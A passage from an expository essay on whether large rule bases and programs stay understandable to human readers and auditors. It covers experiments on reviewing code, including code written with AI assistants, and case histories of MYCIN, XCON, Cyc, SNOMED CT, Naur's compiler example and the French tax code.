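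Complexity counts also give equal weight to constructs that aren't equally hard to understand. Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson found that loops are significantly harder to understand than `if`s, though each adds one point to the complexity score. Only some negations made a condition harder to understand. Norman Peitek and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 programmers as they read short pieces of code, and compared the scans and the programmers' performance with about forty complexity measures. The measures explained comprehension only to a limited degree. The amount of text affected how much attention the programmers needed, and the number of different symbols added to the load on their working memory.

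A certificate based on such a number would therefore fail some clear code and pass some obscure code. It would probably become less reliable once people or machines started writing code to pass it. Suppose a rule limits each function to a complexity of 10. A function with twelve decisions scores 13 and fails, but its author can split it into two functions that each score 7 and pass. The reader still has to follow twelve decisions, and now also has to work out how the two functions fit together.

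Measures like these could still be useful for choosing which parts of a program to inspect first, where a wrong score does little harm. To certify that code is understandable, it would make more sense to test readers directly, by planting faults in a sample of the code and counting how many they find. The result would apply only to readers of similar skill doing a similar task.

### Reviewing code with planted defects

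Code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they go into a product, is the nearest everyday equivalent of an audit. Tobias Baum, Kurt Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review one small change and two larger ones from an open-source program, after planting extra defects in each. Reviewers found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change. The researchers also varied the order in which the parts of a change appeared, but couldn't reliably tell whether the order affected reviewers' efficiency.

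Enrico Fregnan and colleagues found a clearer effect of order. They had 106 participants review a code change with two unrelated defects in different files, and swapped the positions of those files. The odds of finding one defect were 64 percent lower when its file came last than when it came first, while the other defect was about equally easy to find in either position. Review tools often list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect whether anyone notices a defect in it.

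Telling people what to look for helps, but only to a degree. Larissa Braz and colleagues showed 146 people code with a common security flaw, in which a program fails to check the data it receives. Many who missed the flaw at first found it when the researchers warned them that it was there, but sixty people still couldn't find it.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 participants (students, academic staff and professional developers) to find planted faults in a very short method they had never seen, using a description of what it should do. There were five faults, and participants found 67 percent of them on average, in about four minutes. About one in eight of the places they marked was not a planted fault. These were good conditions for a reviewer, because the program was small, the description was correct and everyone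 knew that something was wrong.

### Understanding code that an AI wrote

Oertel and colleagues wanted to compare unfamiliar code with code that people had just produced, with or without a language model. Each participant wrote one program by hand and another with a chatbot. Both programs had to pass a set of tests. The experimenters then planted four faults in each program, and the participants, who hadn't known about this in advance, had to find them.

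| | Written by hand | Written with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of found faults that people spotted from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not applicable |

The chatbot cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, but people then spent half a minute longer looking for faults and missed more of them. This seems worthwhile for a small program that will do little harm. People who copied more of the chatbot's code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each fault. Just over half the participants rated their understanding of the two programs equally.

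According to Oertel and colleagues, none of the 95 older experiments that Wyrich and colleagues collected measured how well people understand their own code. Researchers had little reason to measure this when people had to think a program through to write it.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half of them used a coding agent, which edited the files itself. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code. Afterwards the students answered twelve questions about their own programs, such as which functions they contained and what would happen if a given line changed.

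Students with the agent finished faster and their programs met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which is conventionally a large effect. All the students then had to extend their programs without the agent. Those who had used it did only slightly better, although they started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of that code, the students who had used the chatbot did better.

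How people reviewed the agent's work seemed to affect their scores on the questions. Those who approved its changes one file at a time scored 78 percent, against 62 percent for those who accepted changes by sending the next prompt. But these groups had only seven and six members, and the first group had also scored higher on a test of web programming beforehand. The first group still scored below the average of the students who had written most of their own code.

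People also remember less of a program that an AI helped to write. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, compared 29 students who solved three short problems with ChatGPT and 26 who could use only a conventional web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 percent on the problems and the others 69 percent. In a quiz straight afterwards, without the code to look at, the ChatGPT group scored 41 percent and the others 53 percent. Two days later the scores were 39 and 52 percent, so the ChatGPT group had taken in less to begin with and forgot no faster. By then, 12 of the 29 couldn't recall a single line of what they had submitted, compared with 1 of the 26.

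AI's effect on how well people understand code may depend on what they use it for. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Using an AI assistant lowered scores on a later quiz about the library by 17 percent, or two grade points, and didn't save a statistically significant amount of time. According to InfoQ (2026), those who asked the assistant about concepts scored at least 65 percent, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning from the start.

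In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025) found that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, helped students work on an existing program but did not improve their understanding of it. The students who understood the program best switched from writing code to inspecting it 4.7 times as often as those who understood the program less well.

In an experiment by White and colleagues, access to an AI didn't improve students' scores on comprehension questions about Java programs. The 20 students read programs of about 30, 45 and 70 lines, and could consult Google's Gemini while reading half of the programs. With Gemini available, they responded to the vibrating motor 11.2 percent more slowly, a sign of greater mental load, but didn't report working any harder. Most comprehension scores were already near the maximum, so an AI might still help with harder code.

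Most of these participants were students, and several of the quizzes hid the code, so they tested memory as much as understanding. An auditor can keep the code open and probably hasn't written any of it, so the unseen-code column in Oertel's table applies to her, whoever the author was. But she may also want to ask the author why a line is there. If an agent wrote the program and its user approved the changes without reading them, there may be no person who can answer.

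### Fifteen lines and a million

Hofmeister's programmers read functions of 15 lines, White's students read at most about 70 lines, and each of Oertel's tasks involved a single method. At Hofmeister's median of 84 seconds for 15 lines, a million lines would take about 1,560 hours, or nine to ten months of full-time work. Single-letter names would add about 300 hours.

Like the estimate for rules, this one could be too high or too low. Hofmeister and colleagues suspect that good names matter even more in larger programs, but also note that people who work on a program for a long time may learn its abbreviations and no longer be slowed by them.

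The larger difficulty is that the experimenters chose what people should read. Everything a participant needed was on one screen or in a few files, and in the searches for defects, participants usually knew there was something to find. In a million-line program, a reader must first find the few hundred lines that matter and, as with the library's rules, may never learn that she missed one.

Baum and colleagues planted defects in code changes, some of which reviewers could find only by combining information from different parts of the change. Reviewers with more working memory tended to find more of these defects, but working memory made almost no difference to finding the others. This hints that connecting several functions is harder than reading one. Perhaps the two are partly different skills, and most experiments on source code have tested how well people read a single function.

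## The record of large expert systems and knowledge bases

No experiment has given readers thousands of rules and several years to learn them, but the people who maintained expert systems were in roughly that position. An expert system is a program meant to do some of a specialist's work. In the usual kind, according to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), experts put their knowledge into words and engineers write it explicitly into a knowledge base, which governs most of the program's interesting behaviour. The program applies ready-made tactics more often than it reasons from first principles.

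### How MYCIN answered "why"

MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Physicians and computer scientists worked together to write its rules, which eventually numbered about 500. The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism behind an infection, it found the rules that could identify one and tried to determine whether their conditions held. If no rule could settle a condition, it asked the doctor.

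*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the "history tree" that MYCIN built as it ran. Each node recorded a goal, the rules the program had tried for it, and why any of them had failed. When MYCIN asked a question, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer, one step up the tree. Typing HOW showed what had established a fact, one step down. Every rule was built from a library of 60 standard elements, each with an English template, so the program could translate even newly added rules into English.

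Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. The user types WHY three times. The replies trace the question first to whether the patient is immunosuppressed, then to whether the patient has received steroids, and finally to a rule that takes steroids as evidence for E. coli and two other bacteria as possible causes of the meningitis. Three short rules out of about 500 explain why the program asked the question, and they are drawn from a record of what it did.

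For one part of the explanations, Scott and colleagues relied on their own knowledge of the code that applied the rules, not on that record. They put this knowledge into small routines, each of which could answer one type of question, and never tried to make the program read the code itself. If a programmer had changed how MYCIN applied its rules without updating these routines, its explanations would have stopped being faithful but looked as clear as before.

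### What the rules left out

William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and was soon puzzled by a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. The reason is a chain of causes:

```
a young child takes tetracycline
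-> the drug settles in growing bones
-> the permanent teeth turn dark
-> this is an undesirable change to the body
-> so don't prescribe tetracycline
```

The rule contains only the two ends of this chain. That is enough to predict what MYCIN will recommend, but a doctor who knows the steps in between also knows when to break the rule. If the infection may kill the child, dark teeth may be an acceptable side effect. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example, a rule for combining carbenicillin with another type of antibiotic. It leaves out the reason, that the two drugs reinforce each other against a serious kind of infection.

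Clancey points out that an explanation of the tetracycline rule has no natural end and soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds, so writing down every reason wouldn't have solved the problem. Physicians who followed a rule often couldn't explain why it was right. For the 40 rules about bacterial meningitis, he tried something more modest, a program that connected each rule to a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation of a rule about alcoholism was that drinking lets organisms from the mouth reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. A reader who knows the general story can fill in the remaining steps.

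The rules also didn't state the strategy behind the order of their conditions. Reordering the conditions in a MYCIN rule wouldn't change its logical meaning, but the order determined which questions the doctor got and when. The rule about alcoholism tests whether the patient is older than 17 before it tests whether the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition keeps the program from asking about a child's drinking. It has the same form as the medical conditions around it, so a reader might well take it as evidence that adults are more prone to the infection.

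The order in which MYCIN tried whole rules often had no medical reason behind it. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation it asked about neurosurgery before burns because the neurosurgery rule was number 511 and the burns rule was number 578. A medical student watching the program might look for a clinical reason for that order.

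Some rules were correct only when applied in the right order. Rule 86 classifies an organism as one of two types when nobody knows whether it needs oxygen and the culture is more than two days old. The reasoning is sensible, since an organism that hasn't grown yet may be a slow grower. But the program had to run this rule after all the ordinary rules on the question. Anyone who applied it earlier, as its text seems to allow, would draw a conclusion before looking at the real evidence.

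Clancey also found names whose meanings had drifted. The goal called "significant" came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, because later authors found it convenient to attach their rules to it. MYCIN's results did not suffer, so no one had to notice. The model kept its structural interpretability but lost some of its naming interpretability. The authors had also left out some knowledge because it was so obvious to them. For example, the rules mention E. coli repeatedly, but the knowledge base contains no statement that it is a bacterium.

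When Clancey and his colleagues reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the people who wrote the rules to find out what individual conditions were for. They couldn't work this out from the listing alone, even though they were on the same project, and asking the writers works only while those people are available.

Still, the listing let Clancey find the gaps. He could see that a condition served no medical purpose, ask why it was there, and work out the order of the goals by drawing a diagram of the rules. In a postscript, he credits the uniform rules with much of MYCIN's success and notes that writing medical knowledge down explicitly lets people examine and improve it.

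By 1993, ten years later, Clancey was less hopeful about getting everything into the text. He thought that changing a knowledge base inherently broadened its concepts and that no principled notation could prevent this. He had also noticed a drawback of being explicit. NEOMYCIN contained the general advice to ask broad questions first. If its developers replaced this with the exact conditions under which it is good advice, such as being in a hurry and looking for a rare finding, the program would need data on how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It would also stop applying the advice in unlisted cases where it might help.

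He concluded that "glass box design" is a relation between a system and the practices of the people who use it. He wrote that if he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to find patients on whom it fails and explain why. This exercise is close to an audit, and is a harder test of understanding than a question about a single rule.

### Six thousand rules at Digital

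Unlike MYCIN, XCON grew too large for one person to study all of it, and its knowledge kept changing. Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers with so many options that most orders were unique, and somebody had to work out which parts each order needed and how they fitted together. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, Digital tried to write a conventional program for this, failed, and turned to John McDermott. His rule-based program, first called R1 and later XCON, had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. If that accuracy held throughout, the program made mistakes on between 1,600 and 4,000 orders.

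Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. They considered its performance satisfactory, but it was becoming increasingly hard to change. Wright (1993) gives a similar rate, 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge a year, and says the most serious drawback of the approach is the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid.

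Half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed each year. That is about twelve rules every working day, so the rule set was changing while somebody was still reading it.

Reading the rules also wasn't enough to predict what they would do together. XCON worked forwards from a partly finished configuration. At each step the program found all the rules whose conditions matched, chose one, carried it out, and looked again. When several rules matched, the rule language chose between them by general criteria, such as preferring rules that use the most recently recorded facts. An invented example shows the difficulty:

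```
IF a disk has no place AND cabinet A has a free slot
THEN put the disk in cabinet A

IF a disk has no place AND cabinet B has a free slot
THEN put the disk in cabinet B
```

Suppose both cabinets have a free slot and the program recorded the one in B last, so it puts the disk in B. A colleague then adds a rule about cables that makes the program check cabinet A again and re-record its free slot. A's slot is now the newer fact, so the disk goes into A, although nobody has changed either rule about disks. A trace of the run would show what happened, but to predict it, the maintainer would have had to guess that a rule about cables mattered.

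Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. RIME required developers to make more of the strategy explicit. They assigned rules to a particular subtask and gave them a role in it, such as proposing a next action, choosing between proposals or carrying one out. A maintainer checking what might interfere with a rule for choosing a cabinet then had far fewer rules to look at. Clancey had recommended much the same for MYCIN, which is some evidence that flat lists of rules have a real fault and that it can be repaired without giving up rules.

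It is less clear how much the repair helped. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's *potential* for easier maintenance while Digital was still writing the new version, so they couldn't compare years of work on the two systems. Members of Digital's own team wrote the fullest retrospective, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989). Estimates of the savings differ, and they don't measure how hard the rules were to change. Middlesex University gives $25 million a year, while a University of Auckland course text repeats Digital's claim of around $40 million.

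### Cyc and the hope that size would help

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 and expected the knowledge base to become easier to work on as it grew. The plan in Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), *CYC*, was to spend a decade writing down general knowledge, including facts too obvious for an encyclopaedia, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Expert systems failed abruptly outside their specialities, and general knowledge would give them something to use when their specialist knowledge ran out. Growth would also make new facts easier to add, because people could copy and edit a similar existing fact, and a larger knowledge base would contain closer matches.

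Writing down a single fact could take a lot of work. People encoding an article for Cyc wanted to enter the fact that grebes have small wings, and found six things it might mean. For example, the wings might be short in centimetres, shorter than those of other water birds, or short compared with the rest of the grebe. In the article, it meant that the ratio of wing to body is lower in grebes than in water birds generally, so a large grebe could have longer wings than a tiny bird and still count as small-winged. Cyc got a separate relation for each meaning. This removes an ambiguity in the English, but a reader has to distinguish six similar relations, one of them named `relProportionPartsDescription`.

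In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reports that Cyc had about a million hand-written assertions and 100,000 basic concepts after a person-century of work. Dozens of people were entering knowledge, and two early designs had already failed at that scale.

Lenat's team originally attached a number to each assertion in Cyc to express how certain it was. With dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, they were tempted to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would slightly outweigh another. Anyone adding a rule would have had to know the numbers on all the competing rules. The team dropped most of the numbers and made assertions true by default, sometimes with an explicit note that one is less likely than another. The program now reaches a conclusion by comparing the arguments for and against it.

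The other was a single pool of assertions meant to be true everywhere. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, for example, but this isn't true during heart surgery or in total darkness. Cyc's developers therefore placed each assertion in one or more *contexts*, also called microtheories, with stated assumptions, such as that there is enough light and everyone involved is sighted. When the program uses an assertion from one context in another, it has to bring along any assumptions that the two don't share. In 1995 Cyc had hundreds of contexts, for situations such as weddings, camping trips and supermarkets.

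Contexts are probably the best idea in this record for keeping explicit knowledge readable as it grows. An author working on weddings can read the context for weddings and mostly ignore the rest. Lenat compares contexts to the plates in a suit of armour, each small and solid, meeting the others at a few joints. An auditor would want to know how many connections there are between contexts, and what happens when an assertion crosses several of them.

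General rules also kept Cyc's text short. The knowledge base covered about a thousand occupations. Under one rule, two occupations were more or less unconnected unless one was a special case of the other. Lenat estimates that this rule, together with a thousand statements like "surgeons are doctors", replaced another million rules about which occupations rarely go together. This is the kind of compression Ruthenis hopes for, and here it does seem to help the reader, because a person would put the general rule the same way. But it also makes mistakes harder to contain, since one careless edit to that rule would affect hundreds of thousands of pairs.

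### A thousand steps in plain English

Cyc later grew to more than 25 million rules and assertions and about 1.5 million concepts, according to *Technology Overview*, a brochure from Cycorp, the company that develops it. It had about ten assertions per concept in 1995 and nearly seventeen by the time of the brochure, so the average concept had become more connected to the others.

Cycorp's brochure claims that machine learning can never give a step-by-step account of how it reached a conclusion, "but Cyc always can". Cyc finds chains of reasoning for and against each plausible answer and translates them into English. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors would ask for patients suited to a clinical study, and the system was supposed to give a clear chain of logic for each patient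 it picked. The article presents this as a goal and does not report any test with doctors.

In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same case in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They argued that even long chains of reasoning of this kind can be trustworthy and interpretable, because people can inspect every step and check where the knowledge behind it came from. This is an advantage over a neural network. If Cyc gives a wrong answer, somebody can in principle find the assertion responsible, see who entered it, and correct it.

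However, Cycorp reports that the chains typically run to hundreds or even thousands of steps, so the program selects a few key steps to show and lets the user ask for more detail. A determined auditor could read a thousand steps in under three hours at ten seconds each, but everyone else relies on the program's selection. The experiment with the film ratings also casts doubt on whether people can follow even a four-line justification.

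The length of an argument also matters because Cyc's assertions are true only by default, and rare exceptions can add up over a thousand steps. Cyc also looks for counterarguments, which may catch some of these exceptions, but a reader can still find every step plausible and have poor grounds for believing the conclusion.

Some steps in Cyc's reasoning also depend on code rather than readable assertions. A general theorem prover was far too slow, so Cyc has more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules for jobs such as balancing chemical equations or tracking which organisations belong to which. Each has its own data structures and algorithms. To check a step that a module produced, an auditor has to trust the module or read its code, and together the modules are a large piece of software.

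It is also hard to know how Cyc behaves over all questions. Cycorp gave up on making the whole knowledge base consistent and asks only for local consistency, meaning that neighbouring contexts mostly agree. It compares this to the way people treat the Earth as flat in daily life, although it is round. When the program's reasoning runs into a contradiction far from where it started, it stops searching in that direction. By 1995 Lenat had also given up completeness, so the program may fail to draw a conclusion that follows from its assertions. Both decisions are sensible engineering, but an auditor who asks whether Cyc could ever reach some forbidden conclusion, and gets no argument for it, can't tell whether no such argument exists or the program stopped looking too soon.

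The brochure's own success story shows the same problem. To build a network security application, Cycorp had to add only about 2,500 assertions, which expanded the knowledge base by one ten-thousandth. This supports Lenat's early hope that additions would take less work as the knowledge base grew. But someone who read all of the new assertions would still have read only a tiny fraction of what the application can use.

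### Did Cyc fail, and at what?

Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), an obituary for the project on Liu's own website, gives the final count as 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Liu concludes that Cyc failed. Lenat had predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, the system would start learning by reading and running its own experiments. Liu worked through a large amount of archival material and found no sign that this ever happened.

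Cyc's failure to become intelligent is weak evidence about whether people could understand it. A knowledge base could be clear to its readers without being intelligent, just as an encyclopaedia can. If Cyc had learned by itself, as Lenat hoped, the people who built it might have understood much less of it. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that explicit knowledge becomes unreadable at scale, and the chains of reasoning it printed don't prove that the whole knowledge base stayed clear.

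Some of what Liu reports bears on whether people could understand Cyc. Academics outside the company found it difficult to use, and few of them used it. Publications about Cyc usually described ways of getting knowledge into it and rarely what came out. But bad documentation or an awkward interface can also make a system hard to use, and outsiders had little chance to practise. The useful evidence would be a record of how often Cycorp's own staff correctly predicted the effect of a new assertion in 1995, and again when Cyc held twenty-five times as many assertions. Cycorp hasn't published such a record, if one exists.

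The project has ended, but 32 researchers propose a successor in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025). They write that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource persists in AI.

### The foot in the pelvis

Outsiders have been able to look for mistakes in SNOMED CT, a terminology that health services in many countries use to record diagnoses. It has more than 350,000 concepts. People enter some facts about each concept by hand, and a reasoning program infers which broader categories the concept belongs to.

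*Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, a 2011 paper by Alan Rector, Sam Brandt and Thomas Schneider, examined these categories. Its title refers to one of the errors they found, in which the terminology classified conditions of the foot as conditions of the pelvis. Statements that look sensible can produce this kind of error. In an invented example, one author, thinking of the hip joint, files the leg under "pelvic region", and another correctly files the foot under the leg. The reasoning program combines the two, and a search for patients with pelvic disorders then returns people with sprained toes.

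Once somebody has noticed the sprained toes, the explanation is easy to find, because only two statements are involved and one is obviously the cause. Noticing is harder, because neither author would see anything odd on the screen while making the entry, and nobody asks for a justification of a conclusion they don't know the system has drawn. Rector and his colleagues found the problems by comparing what followed from the statements with what clinicians would expect, rather than by proofreading the statements.

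Checking conclusions takes a lot of labour, and later researchers tried to lower the cost. In 2015 Jonathan Mortensen and colleagues, including Rector, had medical experts and paid members of the public online check 200 of SNOMED CT's category links. The crowd did about as well as any single expert, at roughly a quarter of the cost, and found 39 serious errors that nobody had reported before. In one of them, septic shock was classified as a kind of soft-tissue infection. The 200 links were a small subset, so the error rate can't be extended to the whole terminology. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, even though they were judging single links between two medical terms, about the smallest thing there is to audit in a knowledge base.

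### Who tells these histories

People could trace a single conclusion in each of these systems to the rules or assertions behind it, but no one could survey everything a system might conclude. The trace contained only what the authors had written down, so the reasons missing from MYCIN were also missing from its explanations.

These are case histories, though, and none has a proper comparison. The nearest is Digital's failed attempt at a conventional program, but that is evidence about which kind of program people could build, and nobody maintained the two side by side for seven years. XCON's maintainers might have struggled just as much with ordinary code that had to absorb the same number of new products. Much of the trouble came from Digital's catalogue, which would have changed every year whatever notation the program used.

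Most of the people who described these systems also had a stake in how they were judged. Cycorp was selling Cyc, Digital's engineers were describing their own work, and Clancey's criticism of MYCIN was also an argument for NEOMYCIN. Their accounts may still be right, and Clancey's is persuasive because he prints the rules, so readers can check it. But the number of known errors in a system depends heavily on who could inspect it. SNOMED CT's mistakes are on record largely because outside researchers could run their own reasoning programs on it and publish what they found. Far fewer outsiders could do this with Cyc, so a shorter list of published mistakes is not evidence that Cyc contained fewer.

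## The record of large and ageing software

XCON's maintainers might have had just as much trouble with ordinary code, which has a longer record. Many compilers, tax programs and operating systems are still running long after the people who designed them left. Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) gave the best-known account of why such programs decay.

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is written that way, and how best to fit in an unplanned change.

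According to Naur, nobody can write down everything a programmer understands about a program. To fit in a change well, a programmer has to see that the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought people can't reduce this kind of resemblance to rules, and that the same is true of similarities between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines.

### The compiler that two groups shared

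Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a particular machine. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language on a different computer, and got the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A.

Group B sent its plans to group A for review. In several major cases, the plans did not use facilities that were built into the compiler's structure and described at length in its documentation. Group B instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

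This can happen to competent people. Suppose a compiler keeps one table of the kinds of number it can handle, and every other part uses that table. A newcomer who has to add fractions could add a row to the table or write a special case in each of the forty places where the compiler deals with numbers. Both versions may pass every test, but if the newcomer writes special cases, the next person to add a kind of number will have to find all forty places.

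Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur therefore concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it, and that re-establishing the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". He advised a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

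The example supports a weaker claim, that at least part of the trouble was that readers didn't recognise which written facts mattered. Group B did get the compiler it wanted, and the facilities it overlooked were in the documentation. Naur would reply that this recognition is what he means by a theory. But better indexes, examples or search tools might help people recognise more, and experiments would be needed to find out whether they help enough. Naur's cases came from his own experience or from people with first-hand contact, and he had no comparison group that worked from the documents alone.

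Coding agents have revived the argument over Naur's thesis. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that because agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory of a program has to be kept outside their minds, mainly in the code, where people can also inspect and run it. Even if the theory has to be there, it doesn't follow that the code holds enough of it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) relies more on prose, and argues that well-composed natural language can convey a program's theory very effectively.

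The software engineer Sean Goedecke has argued that programmers can recover a lost theory and sometimes have to work without one. CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) rejects both points. The essay *Holding A Theory* takes a position between the two, treating a program's theory as spread over people, organisations, source files and running systems, and the code as a trace that transmits part of it. On this view, language models lack the theory but are unusually good at following the traces.

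### Three minutes of typing an hour

If programmers have to rebuild a theory of a program before they can change it, they should spend much more time understanding it than typing. In *Measuring program comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) measured this for 78 professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies, across seven projects of 300,000 to 11 million lines.

For two weeks, software on the developers' computers logged every mouse movement and keystroke, with the time and the active window. The researchers divided the log into bursts of activity with no gap longer than a second, and used rules to label each burst. Typing in an editor counted as editing, and clicking through a list of files counted as navigation. Inspecting a program's output, drifting over a page with the mouse, and pausing for between one second and five minutes all counted as comprehension.

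| Activity | Share of 3,148 working hours | Minutes in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 57.6% | 35 |
| Navigation | 24.0% | 14 |
| Editing | 5.0% | 3 |
| Other | 13.4% | 8 |

Pauses are the least reliable part of the measurement, because the log is the same whether a developer spends four minutes looking at the code or out of the window. Xia and colleagues checked their labels against four hours of screen recordings from each of two developers, and the shares of time differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point. But screen recordings can't show what a developer is thinking about during a pause either.

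The 57.6 percent also includes much more than reading the program. Developers spent about 20 percent of their time on comprehension in their programming tools, 27 percent in web browsers and 10 percent in documents. Much of the browsing was to find solutions to technical problems.

Developers with less than three years' experience spent 66 percent of their time on comprehension, those with three to five years 56 percent, and those with more than five years 44 percent. This fits the idea that accumulated knowledge makes later reading quicker. However, the result surprised one senior developer, who thought senior people had to understand more because they review code and design systems.

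Maintenance seems to take more comprehension than new development. The researchers give averages of 63.22 percent for maintenance and 53.54 percent for development, but they print the same two figures for Java and C# projects, which can't be right because the projects fall into different groups. Weighting each project's average by its number of participants gives about 63 and 54 percent, so the gap is probably real. One interviewee said that up to half his team sometimes left during maintenance.

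Xia and colleagues replayed 200 stretches of work in which a developer had spent more than twenty minutes on comprehension. They blamed missing or poor comments in 46 percent of them, missing or unclear documents in 40 percent and meaningless names in 38 percent. The most interesting result for Naur's thesis is that five of the ten developers they interviewed also blamed unfamiliarity with the business that the program served, but the researchers attributed none of the 200 stretches to it. Someone replaying a screen can see that a comment is missing, but not that the developer doesn't know how a bank transfers money between funds.

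The study measured the share of time people spent trying to understand software, not whether they succeeded. This measure also cannot distinguish reading a function from working out how a system fits together. Levy and Feitelson interviewed experienced developers, architects and managers for *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, and concluded that understanding a system is a different activity from understanding code.

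### Lehman's laws

Naur described decay in one compiler. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied successive releases of IBM's operating system OS/360 with his colleague Laszlo Belady, thought that it followed a general pattern. From 1974 he proposed a series of laws, eventually eight, about programs that serve some activity in the world. Three of them bear on whether people can keep understanding a program:

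- *Continuing change*: people must keep adapting the program, or it becomes less and less satisfactory.
- *Increasing complexity*: as they change it, it becomes more complex, unless somebody does work to prevent this.
- *Conservation of familiarity*: the amount that each release adds tends to stay level, because developers and users have to keep their mastery of the system, and too much growth at once weakens it.

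The first law has held up well, and is almost unavoidable for a tax program. The second is difficult to test because it makes an exception for programs whose complexity people have worked to control. Rising complexity fits the law, but stable complexity could also fit it if somebody has done that work. Researchers would have to measure the work separately to test the law properly.

The third makes a more specific prediction, which the Linux kernel seemed to contradict. The kernel is the core of the operating system on most web servers and every Android phone. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu reported in 2000 that it was growing faster and faster, and that device drivers made up most of its code. Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson later examined 810 versions from fourteen years and found support for several of the laws, mainly those about growth and the stability of the development process. But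 the average complexity of the kernel's functions was falling, mostly because developers had added many small ones.

Despite that fall, the kernel as a whole may not have become easier to understand, since adding a thousand simple functions can lower the average while increasing the number of interactions. But the fall does suggest that Lehman's limit on how much a group can stay familiar with depends on how the group divides up the system.

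### The French income tax

French income tax depends on a program that should be easy to understand by most of the standards discussed so far. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) describe their attempt to understand it in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*. The tax authority, the DGFiP, writes the rules in M, a language it designed in 1990. M has no unbounded loops or recursion, so every calculation finishes. Each variable has a plain-language description that relates it to the tax form. After public-records requests under French law, the DGFiP published most of the rules, about 90,000 lines.

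Outsiders still couldn't reproduce anyone's tax. One obstacle was that nobody outside the authority knew exactly what M's statements meant. One of the researchers' examples, put into plainer notation here, lets a family's tax break rise above the minimum only if there are more than two children:

```
if children + 0 > 2:
    tax break = 20% of the tax, or the minimum break if that is larger
otherwise:
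    tax break = the minimum break
```

The `+ 0` is necessary, although it looks like a mistake that should be deleted. In M, a box that the taxpayer left blank has the special value "undefined". Comparing an undefined value with 2 gives an undefined answer, and an `if` with an undefined condition is itself undefined. Without the `+ 0`, a household that left the box for children blank would have an undefined tax break. If a later rule subtracted the break from the tax, M would treat the undefined value as zero, and the household would lose its minimum break without any error message. Adding 0 prevents this by turning the blank into an ordinary zero.

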